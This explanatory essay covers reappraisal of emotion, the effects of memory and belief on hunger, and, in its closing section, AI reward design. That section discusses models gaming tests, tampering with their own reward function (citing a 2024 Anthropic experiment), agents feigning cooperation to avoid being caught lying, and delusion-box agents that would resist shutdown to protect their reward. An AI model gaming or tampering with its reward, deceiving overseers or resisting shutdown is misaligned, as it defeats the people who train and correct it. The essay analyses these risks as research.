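*Cognitive reappraisal of emotion* (Buhle et al., 2014) pooled 48 imaging studies, most of which asked people to reduce a negative emotion. Reappraisal consistently increased activity in regions involved in cognitive control, including the lateral prefrontal cortex, and in the lateral temporal cortex. It consistently reduced activity only in the amygdala, on both sides of the brain.

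The lateral prefrontal cortex, especially its upper part, has few direct connections to the amygdala, so any influence it has on the amygdala probably passes through another region. One candidate is the vmPFC, which researchers have linked to the extinction of learned fear. The other is the lateral temporal cortex, which helps represent what things mean. If the influence passes through the temporal cortex, the prefrontal cortex would help change the meaning of a picture from "a man is bleeding to death" to "an actor is covered in fake blood". The amygdala would then respond less because the information reaching it had changed, not because the prefrontal cortex had inhibited it.

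Buhle and colleagues favoured the route through meaning because the temporal cortex became more active during reappraisal and the vmPFC did not. *Executive and semantic processes in reappraisal of negative stimuli* also reports more temporal activity, in 21 studies with 437 people. *The neural basis of explicit and implicit emotion regulation* reports that temporal regions are more active when people regulate an emotion deliberately than when they do so automatically. However, these meta-analyses probably share many studies, and thinking of a new interpretation should activate regions that represent meaning whether or not it affects the amygdala.

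The same caution applies to the prefrontal cortex. In *Distinct Contributions of the Dorsolateral Prefrontal and Orbitofrontal Cortex during Emotion Regulation*, 58 people reappraised neutral pictures as well as negative ones. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper part of the lateral prefrontal cortex, was active for both, so it may respond to the mental effort of reappraising. Only the lateral orbitofrontal cortex was specifically involved in reappraising negative pictures.

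Brain stimulation gives better evidence of cause. The review *Emotion Regulation and Brain Mechanisms* describes an experiment that used magnetic pulses to make the right vlPFC more active. During reappraisal, the stimulation increased the vlPFC's coupling with the vmPFC and reduced activity in the amygdala and insula. It did not do this when people only looked at the pictures.

The result supports the vmPFC route, and it needn't conflict with the meta-analysis, because two regions can become more closely coupled without either becoming more active on average. But it also fits the idea that the prefrontal cortex works by supplying a new interpretation. If stimulating the vlPFC simply inhibited the amygdala, it should have done so during passive viewing too. The pulses may just have made people better at thinking of other interpretations. The experiment also doesn't show that people felt better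 because their amygdala was less active. Testing people with damage to the right vlPFC would help show whether reappraisal requires that region.

### The amygdala result

Ke Bo, Tor Wager and colleagues tried to separate the brain systems that produce an emotion from those that regulate it. They used two existing sets of scans from the University of Pittsburgh, one of 182 people and the other of 176, taken while participants saw pictures such as bloody scenes and frightening animals (Dartmouth, 2024). The researchers compared negative pictures with neutral ones to find activity related to producing an emotion, and compared reappraisal with natural viewing to find activity related to regulating it.

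Using Bayes factors, which can also favour no effect, they found four systems that appeared in both datasets:

| System | Negative pictures, compared with neutral ones | Reappraisal, compared with natural viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal cortex | No increase | More active |
| Frontal, parietal and insular regions | More active | More active |
| Mostly subcortical regions, including the amygdala, hypothalamus and periaqueductal gray (PAG) | More active | No change |
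| Regions towards the back of the cortex | More active | Less active |

The amygdala therefore responded to negative pictures, and reappraisal did not change that response. The same was true of the hypothalamus and PAG, which belong to the steering subsystem in Byrnes's model. Reappraisal did reduce some emotion-related activity in the cortex.

Bo told Dartmouth that the cortex is really responsible for generating emotional responses, through the meaning it attaches to events. This claim goes further than the data, because the subcortical regions also became active when people saw negative pictures, and they may contribute to an emotion even if reappraisal doesn't change them.

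The amygdala result has held up in a larger analysis. Across four samples totalling 730 people, Sicorello and colleagues found that reappraisal changed amygdala activity by only 0.01 standard deviations. The data favoured no effect by about 33 to 1. Two of the four samples appear to be the ones Bo had used, so this is only partly an independent replication. The amygdala's response to the negative pictures was also small (*d* = 0.16), and there might be more for reappraisal to reduce when someone feels a strong fear.

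The fall in amygdala activity found by pooling 48 earlier studies is harder to explain. Such meta-analyses combine the brain locations that papers report, so a paper that finds no change in the amygdala contributes no location there. Many researchers were also particularly interested in the amygdala, and some, like Ochsner, used a lower threshold there. These practices could make a weak or inconsistent effect look reliable.

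Timing may matter too. Pierce, Blair and colleagues (2022), in *Reappraisal-related downregulation of amygdala BOLD activation occurs only during the late trial window*, followed the response through the whole trial and found no reduction while people looked at the picture, only later, around the time they gave their rating. An analysis of the viewing period alone would miss it. But such a late reduction can't easily explain how reappraisal interrupts the first emotional reaction, and it could partly reflect the act of rating.

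Bo and colleagues also found that regions involved in reappraisal have many receptors for opioids and cannabinoids, both of which contribute to placebo relief. The presence of these receptors doesn't show that reappraisal uses them, though. Repeating the task with naloxone would test whether reappraisal depends on opioids.

### Ratings, stress and intense emotion

The standard task invites biased reporting, because researchers tell people to make themselves feel less bad and then ask how bad they feel.

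Brain scans have not resolved this doubt. Sicorello and colleagues tested a brain pattern that other researchers had trained to predict negative feelings. As expected, its response rose strongly when people saw negative pictures (*d* = 0.69), but it rose slightly further when they reappraised them (*d* = 0.15). Either reappraisal did not make people feel better, or the pattern also responds to something else, such as the effort of reappraisal. People with a larger fall in amygdala activity reported only slightly more relief, with a correlation of 0.08 that accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people.

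Reflexes provide better evidence that reappraisal can change more than a rating. Ochsner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people tried to increase, maintain or decrease their reactions to unpleasant photographs while researchers measured how hard they blinked when startled. A startled person usually blinks harder when afraid, and the strength of the blink is hard to fake. The participants' blinks became stronger or weaker in line with the instructions. However, the experimenters had not told them which strategy to use, and only learned afterwards that they had probably reappraised the photographs. *The Neural Bases of Distraction and Reappraisal* (2010) also cites studies in which reappraisal changed bodily measures of arousal.

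Reappraisal may fail under stress, when people need it most. Candace Raio, Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues (2013) taught volunteers to fear a picture by pairing it with a shock, then trained them to think about it differently. The next day, some volunteers held a hand in ice water to induce stress before using the technique. The unstressed volunteers sweated less at the picture than they had before, but the stressed volunteers did not. Deliberate thought depends heavily on the prefrontal cortex, which works less well under stress, so the result fits the idea that reappraisal requires this region. However, the ice water could also have made the fear stronger and harder to reduce.

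Intense emotions are also harder to reappraise. It is easier to imagine a happy ending for a stranger in a photograph than for one's own child in hospital, and people in great distress may struggle to think of any other interpretation. Sicorello and colleagues note that reappraisal may suit very intense emotions less well than other strategies do. The studies they pooled were of healthy people, who mostly viewed pictures. Researchers told participants when to reappraise and let them practise first, whereas in daily life people have to notice the chance to reappraise and decide to take it.

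### Blocking a reaction or changing what triggers it

No innate detector can tell a dying man from an actor, so the cortex must interpret the picture before most of the emotion in these experiments can arise. In Byrnes's model, a new interpretation should change the learned predictions that reach the hardwired circuits. The person would then react less because the trigger was gone, just as someone relaxes on realising that what looked like a snake on the path is a piece of rope. The innate reaction to a real snake would still be intact.

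Bo's results don't fully support this account. If reappraisal removed the trigger or directly blocked the hypothalamus and PAG, activity in these regions should have fallen as well, but it did not. The results fit best with a change in how the cortex evaluates the scene, while the deeper regions keep responding to it. The first few seconds of viewing may already have triggered them, or they may respond to features such as blood or a snake's shape however the person interprets the scene. But a scanner can miss a change in a small group of brainstem cells, and the startle experiment suggests that reappraisal can affect at least one reflex.

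Researchers could separate these possibilities by using two threats that cause equal fear: a dark shape that suddenly expands, which needs no interpretation, and a harmless-looking light that volunteers have been told signals a shock. The volunteers would try to reappraise both threats while the researchers measured their startle blinks and sweating. If reappraisal works by changing the trigger, it should reduce the reaction to the light much more than the reaction to the shape. If the prefrontal cortex can block the reaction directly, both reactions should fall by about the same amount.

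## How memory, belief and restraint affect hunger

Hunger reflects a need that grows until a person eats. Reinterpreting a situation cannot meet that need, although it can relieve distress, as when someone decides that a bleeding man is an actor. But what people remember eating and what they believe about their food can change how hungry they feel and how much they eat, and people can refuse food however hungry they are. How hungry someone feels, how much they value a particular food, and whether they eat it are different things, and most experiments measure only one or two of them.

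### People who forget their meals

Rozin, Dow and colleagues (1998), in *What Causes Humans to Begin and End a Meal*, studied two patients with such severe amnesia that they remembered almost nothing for more than a minute. The researchers tested each patient on three occasions, offering a second lunch 10 to 30 minutes after the first. Both patients readily ate it, and after another 10 to 30 minutes they usually started on a third.

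Another patient, known as H.M., lost the ability to form new memories after brain surgery. In *Eating behavior as a new frontier in memory research*, Seitz, Tomiyama and Blaisdell (2021) report that he once ate a full meal a minute after finishing an identical one. His hunger ratings did not depend on whether he had just eaten.

These cases show that people may eat again soon after a meal, but not that they do so because they forgot it. *Regulation of Memory Function by Feeding-Relevant Biological Systems* points out that the damage in such patients extends beyond the hippocampus, for example to the amygdala, so they may also have trouble sensing that they are full. Researchers have ruled out the explanation that amnesic patients don't tire of a food as they eat it, as people normally do. Seitz and colleagues cite a study in which they did. The patients may also have eaten without being especially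 hungry, since someone who doesn't remember having lunch and sees one on the table at midday has a good reason to eat it.

### Soup from a hidden pump

Brunstrom, Burn and colleagues (2012), in *Episodic Memory and Appetite Regulation in Humans*, gave healthy people a false memory of how much they had eaten. A pump hidden behind a screen could slowly add or remove soup through the bottom of a bowl while a volunteer ate. Of 100 volunteers, half were shown 300 ml of tomato soup and half were shown 500 ml. In each half, 25 people actually ate 300 ml and 25 ate 500 ml. The researchers replaced six others who had noticed the trick.

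Right after the meal, people who had eaten more were less hungry, whatever portion they had seen. An hour later, neither the amount seen nor the amount eaten made a significant difference. Two and three hours after the meal, people who had seen the larger portion were less hungry, whatever amount they had eaten.

In a separate check, 20 people came back after two hours and poured out the amount they remembered eating. Those who had seen 300 ml but eaten 500 ml poured 475 ml on average. Those who had seen 500 ml but eaten 300 ml poured 601 ml, so the pump had evidently given the two groups different memories of how much they ate.

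The experiment doesn't show that memory generally outweighs the body's own signals. The soup had 38 kcal per 100 g, so the larger portion contained only about 76 kcal more, which the body may not register three hours later. The effect of the amount seen on hunger was only just significant at three hours, and ratings of fullness did not depend on the amount seen or the amount eaten. Disappointment at seeing a small portion could have made people report more hunger, although Brunstrom and colleagues argue that this extra hunger should have appeared immediately after the meal.

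Reminding people of a real meal can also reduce how much they eat. *Cognitive Control of Eating* reviews experiments in which people ate less of an afternoon snack after recalling that day's lunch, but not after recalling the previous day's lunch.

Other attempts to change eating through memory have failed. In *Effects of eating rate on satiety*, people who ate soup quickly and people who ate it slowly remembered portions that differed by 109 ml, nearly as much as in Brunstrom's check, but the two groups reported similar hunger and ate similar amounts of a snack. They sucked the soup through a tube from a container they couldn't see, so they may have been unsure of their memory of the portion. If the brain weights a memory by its precision, as the Bayesian theory of pain proposes for expectations, an uncertain memory should have less influence. In *Remembered Meal Satisfaction, Satiety, and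 Later Snack Food Intake*, people who dwelt on what was disappointing about a lunch later remembered it as less satisfying, but did not snack more than others.

### Expected satiety

Expected satiety is how long a person expects a food to keep hunger away. To measure it, researchers ask people to taste a food and then adjust the pictured portion of another, such as pizza, until they expect both to keep hunger away for equally long. Someone who matches an omelette to 500 kcal of pizza on Monday and 400 kcal on Tuesday expected Monday's omelette to keep hunger away for longer. Expected satiation, a closely related measure, is how full people expect a food to make them.

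The day after eating soup, Brunstrom's volunteers judged how filling a new 400 ml bowl would be. Those who had seen the larger portion the day before expected the new bowl to be more filling, regardless of how much they had actually eaten. A mistaken belief about one meal can therefore affect what people expect of the next, much as false expectations about pain can reinforce themselves.

Brown, Duncan and colleagues (2020), in *We are what we (think we) eat*, changed how filling people expected a solid food to be. Twenty-six people ate the same three-egg omelette for breakfast on two mornings a week apart. Beforehand, the researchers showed them four eggs on one morning and two on the other, and said these were the ingredients. After the "four-egg" omelette, people ate 69 kcal less at lunch (95% confidence interval 4 to 136) and 167 kcal less over the day (26 to 309) than after the "two-egg"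 one.

Hunger ratings did not differ overall between the two days, though they changed somewhat differently over the morning. People who thought they had eaten a big breakfast may simply have decided they needed less lunch. The afternoon and evening figures came from food diaries, so the same belief could also have affected what people wrote down.

### Meal memories in the hippocampus

Researchers can disrupt a rat's memory of a meal by silencing neurons in its hippocampus. In *Postmeal Optogenetic Inhibition of Dorsal or Ventral Hippocampal Pyramidal Neurons*, Hannapel and colleagues (2019) used light to do this just after a meal, when the memory would still be forming. The rats started their next meal sooner and ate more, although the neurons were working normally again by then. The same thing happened after the rats drank a saccharin solution, which supplies no energy, so the treatment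 can't have worked by preventing the brain from registering calories.

*Ventral hippocampus neurons encode meal-related memory* (Décarie-Spain, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that activity in the ventral (lower) hippocampus of five male rats fell while they ate and rose in the pauses between bouts of eating, when rats often look around. Rats with a larger rise later remembered better where they had found food.

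The researchers then destroyed the neurons that had been active during a meal. Rats that lost these neurons were worse at remembering where food had been, but they could still learn the location of an escape route. Destroying neurons that had responded to a predator's smell did not impair memory for the location of food.

Many of the meal-responsive neurons project to the lateral hypothalamus, which helps control eating. Silencing this connection for a few hours made rats eat more because they waited less time between meals, though the meals were no bigger. This fits the idea that the rats had lost track of when they last ate, but the silencing also affected neurons that do not respond to meals. Permanently destroying the meal-responsive neurons instead made rats eat larger but fewer meals, and their total intake did not change.

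The hippocampus can also promote eating. Yang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Separate orexigenic hippocampal ensembles shape dietary choice by enhancing contextual memory*, found that separate groups of neurons in its upper part respond to fat and to sugar and increase the motivation to eat. In Byrnes's terms, the hippocampus belongs to the learning subsystem and gives the hypothalamus information about past meals. This information is normally accurate, and the gut may no longer provide it.

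### Can a label change a hunger hormone?

The empty stomach releases ghrelin, a hormone that acts on the hypothalamus to increase hunger. Ghrelin levels normally fall after a meal. In *Mind Over Milkshakes*, Crum, Corbin and colleagues (2011) gave 46 people the same 380-kcal milkshake twice, a week apart, labelled once as an "indulgent" 620-kcal shake and once as a "sensible" 140-kcal one. Ghrelin fell more steeply after the "indulgent" shake, as if people had consumed more.

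*The Power of Suggestion* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2022) followed the same plan with 50 people and a breakfast of granola and yogurt. *Effects of Placebo Interventions on Subjective and Objective Markers of Appetite* (Hoffmann, Lanz and colleagues, 2018) used inert capsules instead. The researchers told 30 people that the capsule might make them feel full, 30 that it might increase their appetite, and 30 that it would do neither.

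| Experiment | What people believed | Ratings | Ghrelin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crum and colleagues | The milkshake had 620 or 140 kcal | No difference in hunger | Fell more after "620 kcal" |
| Watson and colleagues | The breakfast had 500 or 250 kcal | Fuller after "500 kcal", but no difference in hunger | No difference |
| Brown and colleagues | The omelette had four or two eggs | No overall difference | No difference |
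| Hoffmann and colleagues | The capsule might make them full | Less hungry and fuller | No difference |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | The capsule might increase appetite | No difference | Higher, but only in women |

In Crum and colleagues' study, only the hormone response matched what people believed they had drunk. Hunger ratings were the same for both shakes, although Crum and colleagues write in their summary that satiety matched belief. The statistical evidence was also modest (*p* = 0.02 for the change after drinking), and nobody measured how much people ate later.

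Watson's labels differed by 250 kcal, compared with 480 in Crum's study, so they may have created too weak a belief to have an effect. Watson also measured only the active form of ghrelin, in the 38 people with complete results. But Brown measured total ghrelin, as Crum had, and also found no difference. Crum's milkshake result looks less secure than its fame suggests. The evidence that belief alone can change an unconscious bodily process is therefore weaker than the evidence that conditioning can change hormones.

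Felt hunger also did not change in step with ghrelin in either of Hoffmann's placebo groups. One group felt less hungry with no change in ghrelin, and women in the other had more ghrelin without feeling hungrier. *Satiety-enhancing placebo intervention decreases selective attention to food cues* concludes that placebos do not produce fullness through ghrelin. It also reports that food cues attracted less attention after the fullness placebo. Politeness is a less likely explanation for this result than for a change in hunger ratings, but each group had only 10 to 12 people.

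This placebo effect on appetite may fade quickly. In *Taking Placebos as Needed to Reduce Appetite* (Unger and Schienle, 2023), 41 people could take a placebo whenever their appetite rose, while 34 others took nothing. Over a week, the placebo group reported less appetite only on the first two days.

A more elaborate deception seems to have had a larger effect on the gut. Cassady, Considine and Mattes (2012), in *Beverage consumption, appetite, and energy intake*, gave 52 adults liquid or solid snacks with the same energy and nutrients. A staged demonstration persuaded people that a snack would be either liquid or solid in the stomach, although all the snacks ended up liquid. According to Watson and colleagues, people were hungrier and less full when the snack was liquid or they believed it would become liquid. They also released less insulin and GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite.

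Brunstrom and colleagues add that beliefs about food can change how fast the stomach empties. If so, a belief can alter the signal the gut sends to the brain. But Watson found no change in GLP-1, so this needs a direct replication that includes both the demonstration and the hormone measurements.

### How nutrients correct a false prediction

AgRP neurons are the hypothalamic cells through which hunger suppresses lasting pain in mice. They become more active the longer an animal goes without food, and stimulating them makes a mouse eat voraciously. *The Ghrelin-AgRP Neuron Nexus in Anorexia Nervosa* describes experiments in which destroying these neurons in adult mice sharply reduced eating and body weight. Destroying them in newborn mice had little effect, so a developing brain can compensate for their loss.

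*Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* reports that the activity of AgRP neurons falls within seconds when a hungry animal sees or smells food, often before the first bite. The size of the fall predicts how much the animal is about to eat, according to *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat*. These recordings show that the neurons respond to a prediction that food is coming. Neuroscientists had long thought that hormones and nutrients controlled them, and that their activity should therefore fall gradually as an animal eats.

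The fall in AgRP activity does not last if the expected calories don't arrive. In 2017 Zhenwei Su, Amber Alhadeff and Nicholas Betley compared foods with and without calories in hungry mice. Both reduced AgRP activity at first, but only food with calories kept it low. Nutrients delivered straight to the stomach also reduced the activity, in proportion to their calories, even though the mice did not see or taste any food.

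Part of this signal travels from the gut by nerve. *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs* describes an experiment in which glucose in the small intestine reduced the activity of AgRP neurons. A drug that blocks one kind of sugar detector in the gut prevented this. Damage to the splanchnic nerve, which runs from the gut to the spinal cord, weakened the effect, but cutting the vagus nerve did not.

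Su and colleagues also found that mice learn the prediction from a food's nutrients. After experiencing a food's calories once, mice responded to its sight and smell with a rapid fall in AgRP activity. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* suggests that this fall helps mice learn which surroundings go with food. When the researchers kept the neurons active throughout training, the mice did not learn this.

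Mice keep eating once their hunger neurons have gone quiet, apparently because these neurons have a lasting effect. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports that stimulating them for just one minute before food arrived made mice eat more afterwards. With 30 to 60 minutes of stimulation, the mice ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight. Later experiments indicate that NPY, the signalling molecule that also carries hunger's effect on pain, maintains this drive. A misleading smell can therefore silence the neurons without immediately ending the motivation to eat.

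These findings closely resemble Byrnes's account of digestive enzymes, in which ground truth from the body overrides a wrong prediction. The experiments show that a hardwired hunger circuit can use learned information without depending on it for long, but they don't show that the cortex supplies the prediction.

The false belief in Brunstrom's experiment lasted much longer, still affecting hunger after three hours. This needn't contradict the mouse results, because the mice were given food with no calories, whereas every volunteer had eaten real soup. The body may tolerate small errors and correct large ones. Leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases in proportion to the body's fat reserves, provides a slower check. If a belief about breakfast made someone eat too little every day, their fat stores would shrink and leptin would fall, which would make AgRP neurons more active. Researchers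 could find out how large an error the body tolerates by repeating the soup experiment with portions that differ by several hundred kcal.

### Valuing a food less

Dieters often turn down food they would enjoy. Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel (2009) scanned the brains of 37 dieters to see how they do it. The dieters rated foods for taste and for health. They then chose between each food and a reference food they had rated as neutral on both, knowing they would have to eat one of their choices. Nineteen often refused tasty but unhealthy foods, while the other 18 chose mainly by taste.

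In both groups, activity in the vmPFC matched the value people placed on a food when choosing. In the self-controlled group it reflected both taste and health, and in the other group only taste. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when people exercised self-control, and its activity was linked to vmPFC activity. Hare and colleagues concluded that the dorsolateral region changes the value signal in the vmPFC.

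If a slice of cake scores +2 for taste and −3 for health, a dieter who ignores health values it at 2 and eats it. One who counts health fully values it at −1 and declines, even though the cake tastes just as good to both. This kind of self-control adds a consideration to the choice and need not suppress pleasure. It also doesn't require hunger to fall, though the experiment was not designed to test whether hunger fell.

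The scans can't show which region influenced the other. The two groups also differed from the start, so some of the self-controlled dieters may have cared more about health. A stronger test would be to temporarily disrupt the dorsolateral region and check whether the same people then gave less weight to health.

A food's value can also rise when hunger is low. Seitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned to press one button for chocolate and another for popcorn. After eating their fill of chocolate, they pressed more for popcorn. But a cue they had learned to associate with chocolate still made them press the chocolate button more.

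### Refusing food while hungry

The Minnesota Starvation Experiment shows that people can act against hunger for months without getting rid of it. In 1944 and 1945, Ancel Keys and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota studied 36 conscientious objectors who had volunteered for research on how to feed starving people after the war. After a period of normal eating, the researchers cut the men's food roughly in half for 24 weeks, and the men lost about a quarter of their body weight.

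Most of them kept to the diet, but their hunger did not fade. They thought and talked about food constantly, licked their plates and collected recipes. A few ate in secret. When the restrictions ended, many ate enormous meals, and some said they were still hungry afterwards.

The men had agreed to the experiment, believed in its purpose and knew when it would end. If conviction could stop the hunger signal, it should have done so here. Instead, food became more valuable to them, and they kept from eating through both will and supervision. There was no comparison group, but such large changes in the same men are unlikely to have another cause. The result supports Byrnes's view that a hunger striker still has a drive to eat, but other motives outweigh it.

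Anorexia nervosa is harder to classify. People with this disorder eat too little even when dangerously thin. Their ghrelin levels are usually high, so their bodies still seem to signal a need for food. Researchers disagree about what happens to that signal. Some people may feel less hunger, and others may feel hungry but have a stronger fear of gaining weight. Seitz and colleagues cite evidence that people with anorexia learn less from rewards, along with models in which eating little and exercising become rewarding in themselves. Another proposal is that restriction begins as a deliberate choice and becomes a habit. In support, Karin Foerde and colleagues (2015) found that women with anorexia used the dorsal striatum, a region involved in habits, more than healthy women did when choosing food.

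These explanations could all be partly right. Starvation itself also changes the brain, so differences between patients and healthy people may result from the illness. Studies that follow people at high risk from before they lose weight, and measure hunger, food value and eating separately, would help show which of these changes first.

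## Could an AI's learned model change its own reward signal?

When a hungry mouse smells food, its AgRP neurons become less active, but the effect does not last if the food has no calories. A learned prediction changes a hardwired signal, and the body then corrects the signal if the prediction was wrong. Some AI systems also learn from a reward signal, and whether their predictions can change it depends on how engineers compute the reward.

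In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions and receives a number as its reward. Training makes the actions that led to a high reward more likely. An agent may also have a world model, a learned representation it uses to predict events and the results of its actions.

### Three ways to compute a reward

The simplest reward is an outside measurement. A program that plays the board game Reversi can get +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and ordinary code can count the pieces to determine who won. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes points out that swapping these two numbers would train the program to be extremely good at losing. The program's own expectations don't change the reward, so if it wrongly predicts a win, it still gets −1 when it loses.

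Simple code cannot determine whether an essay is good, so for goals like this engineers can use a separate judge, often a second network trained to predict people's ratings. The judge makes mistakes, and the agent may learn to write essays that the judge rates too highly. Byrnes notes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that such a judge is reliable only for work similar to its training examples, so developers commonly penalise the agent for producing work too different from them.

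The reward could also depend partly on the agent's own predictions. For example, a cleaning robot's reward might combine the reading from a dirt sensor with the robot's own estimate of how clean the room is.

We can tell these designs apart by changing what the robot believes while keeping the room and the robot's behaviour the same. A placebo experiment does much the same when it applies the same heat but leads people to believe that an inert cream will reduce the pain. The change of belief affects a reward computed from the robot's own predictions, but not an outside measurement or a separate judge's score. Only the design that uses the robot's predictions closely resembles a brainstem that takes input from the cortex. A separate judge also relies on learned knowledge, but that knowledge is not part of the robot's own model.

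### When the model or the sensor is wrong

Let *s* be the sensor's reading, from 0 for a filthy room to 1 for a spotless one, and let *m* be the world model's estimate on the same scale. The reward is

*r* = (1 − *w*)*s* + *wm*

where *w* is the weight on the model. Suppose the room is dirty and its true cleanliness is 0.2. The robot's model could be wrong about this, or something could fool the sensor, such as a photograph of a clean floor stuck over the camera.

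| Weight on the model | Reward if the model is wrong (*s* = 0.2, *m* = 1) | Reward if the sensor is wrong (*s* = 1, *m* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| *w* = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| *w* = 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.28 |

A high weight on the model makes a false belief very rewarding, but it also protects the reward from misleading sensor readings, so no value of *w* is best in both cases.

How long a false belief lasts depends on how the model learns. Suppose engineers train *m* to predict later sensor readings, and each reading closes a tenth of the gap between *m* and *s*. After 20 readings, *m* has fallen from 1 to about 0.30, and the reward at *w* = 0.9 to about 0.29. Eventually both reach 0.2 and the error disappears.

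If *m* learned from the reward, which already contains *m*, the reward would still be 0.79 after 20 readings. Similarly, false expectations fade slowly when people learn from the pain they feel.

If engineers instead train *m* to maximize *r*, the error never disappears. Raising *m* always raises *r*, whatever the sensor reads, so training pushes *m* to its maximum and keeps it there. Even a model that started with the correct estimate of 0.2 would end up at 1.

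Training on sensor readings has two weaknesses of its own. First, it needs new readings, and a robot that gets 0.92 for a dirty room has little reason to go back and check it. Second, the readings have to be accurate. If the photograph stays over the camera, *m* will also learn to predict a clean floor, unless the robot has other evidence, such as a second camera.

### Why a reward might need to read beliefs

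A reward for something as abstract as human flourishing needs some input from a system that has learned the concept, so *w* cannot be 0, even if relying on outside measurements alone might seem safest. A hardwired circuit with no world model cannot refer directly to a learned concept. It can detect sugar on the tongue, but nobody knows how to write code that detects human flourishing.

Byrnes gives a simpler example in *Reward Function Design* (2025). Genes can build a detector for a large spider in plain view, but not for a spider that someone has good reason to think is behind the sofa. If spiders were unpleasant only when seen, people could feel better by closing their eyes, and they would gradually learn that hidden spiders don't matter. A learned predictor prevents this by triggering the same unpleasant reaction at the thought of a nearby spider.

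Similarly, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, since the reward function cannot respond to a lie it misses. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, and he argues that such rewards will eventually produce AI systems that pretend to cooperate. A reward function that could detect an intention to deceive would not depend on catching the lie.

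The claim about lying is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish the conclusion about pretended cooperation. An agent that loses reward when it is caught lying in training might learn to be honest in general, particularly if the trainers catch nearly every lie. Byrnes thinks it would more easily learn to avoid getting caught, but nobody has settled which it would learn. He also doesn't think reading an agent's thoughts is enough to make it safe. He expects curiosity, a reward that depends on what the agent knows, to make the problem worse.

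Connecting a reward to an abstract concept is also difficult in practice. Byrnes suggested that people could label the moments in videos that show human flourishing. A predictor would learn from the labels, and the AI would get a reward whenever its thoughts activated that predictor. He called the method lousy but gave it a more than zero chance of working. The predictor would have to work in situations unlike any in the videos, and nobody could easily check whether it still responded to human flourishing.

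People may already reward themselves through their beliefs. Byrnes proposes that people have an innate drive for approval, and that imagining a friend's admiration triggers a little of the same reward. He suspects that some people do this 10,000 times a day, and he calls the result pride. The number and much of the mechanism are guesses. He describes imagined approval as only "a faint echo" of the real thing, which corresponds to a small *w* in the robot's reward. If *w* were large, people might be content with imagined approval alone.

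### Tampering, gaming and disobeying a reward

Writers on AI often use "reward hacking" or "wireheading" for several different problems. The word "wireheading" comes from a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and the rats kept pressing a lever to stimulate themselves. It helps to separate four cases for an agent that learns from rewards.

| Case | What happens | Human example | AI example |
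|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | The agent changes the process that produces its reward | Taking a drug that acts directly on pleasure | Altering the program that computes the reward |
| Gaming | The process works as designed but measures the wrong thing | Memorising past exam answers | Writing code that passes the tests but doesn't do the job |
| Learning other values | Training produces a goal that differs from the reward | Loving a pet more than food | Seeking red objects because the goal in training was red |
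| Acting against the reward | The agent knowingly gives up a reward | Refusing to try an addictive drug | Finishing a task when a reward is available for abandoning it |

A better measurement would prevent gaming but not tampering, because an agent that controls its reward does not need to satisfy the measurement. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) makes this point, although it counts tampering as a kind of reward hacking. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) does not count gaming as "reward tampering".

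Some cases fall between gaming and tampering. In one experiment, a robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The camera and the reward worked normally, which suggests gaming. But the hand also corrupted the information that the reward relied on, which is a form of tampering.

People sometimes tamper with a reward to reduce it. Byrnes gives the example of an opioid addict who takes naltrexone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors. The person believes taking opioids is bad, so they change the reward to agree with their values. Engineers might not want an AI to have the same ability, because a system that can edit its reward to match its current goals can also prevent anyone from correcting those goals.

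Researchers have seen language models game their rewards much more often than tamper with them directly. Models often find unintended ways to satisfy a test, especially in programming. In 2024 Anthropic trained a model on tasks that increasingly rewarded gaming, then gave it the chance to alter its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This was an artificial test of an older model, so it is weak evidence of how often more capable agents would tamper.

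### Agents with a delusion box

The theoretical argument that capable agents will tamper is older than these experiments. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined an agent with a "delusion box", a device it can program to replace its sensor readings. They considered four idealised agents, each with unlimited computing power, that learn about their environment by weighing every program that could be producing their observations.

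An agent that maximises reward will program the box to report a reward of 1 forever once it is sufficiently confident that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and *q* the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *Pq* + (1 − *P*), even if a world without a box would provide the maximum reward. The agent will use the box when *P* is greater than 1/(2 − *q*). If *q* is 0.5, it needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists.

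An agent that seeks a goal also uses the box when faking the right observations is quicker than achieving the goal. An agent that wants to make correct predictions uses it too, because it can replace its real observations with a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, since observations it made up teach it nothing about the outside world.

The agent that maximises reward would need to fake only the reward and could still observe everything else, whereas the agents that seek goals or predictions would have to replace their observations and could no longer see the world. A placebo could likewise change how bad a pain feels while the brain still receives the danger signal, or it could suppress the signal itself.

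Ring and Orseau also considered what happens if the world can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, because the box will provide the maximum reward as long as the agent's code stays intact. This is more worrying than an agent that stops doing its task, because attempts to switch it off would threaten its reward.

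Their conclusion follows almost directly from how they define the agents. An agent that plans to maximise a signal will take control of the signal if it can. This doesn't show that training an ordinary neural network would produce such an agent.

One possible remedy is to change what the agent tries to maximise. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in which the agent judges outcomes by its model of the world instead of its observations. Such an agent would recognise the delusion box's picture as false and gain nothing from using the box. In the robot's case, *m* stays at 0.2 even though the camera shows a clean floor.

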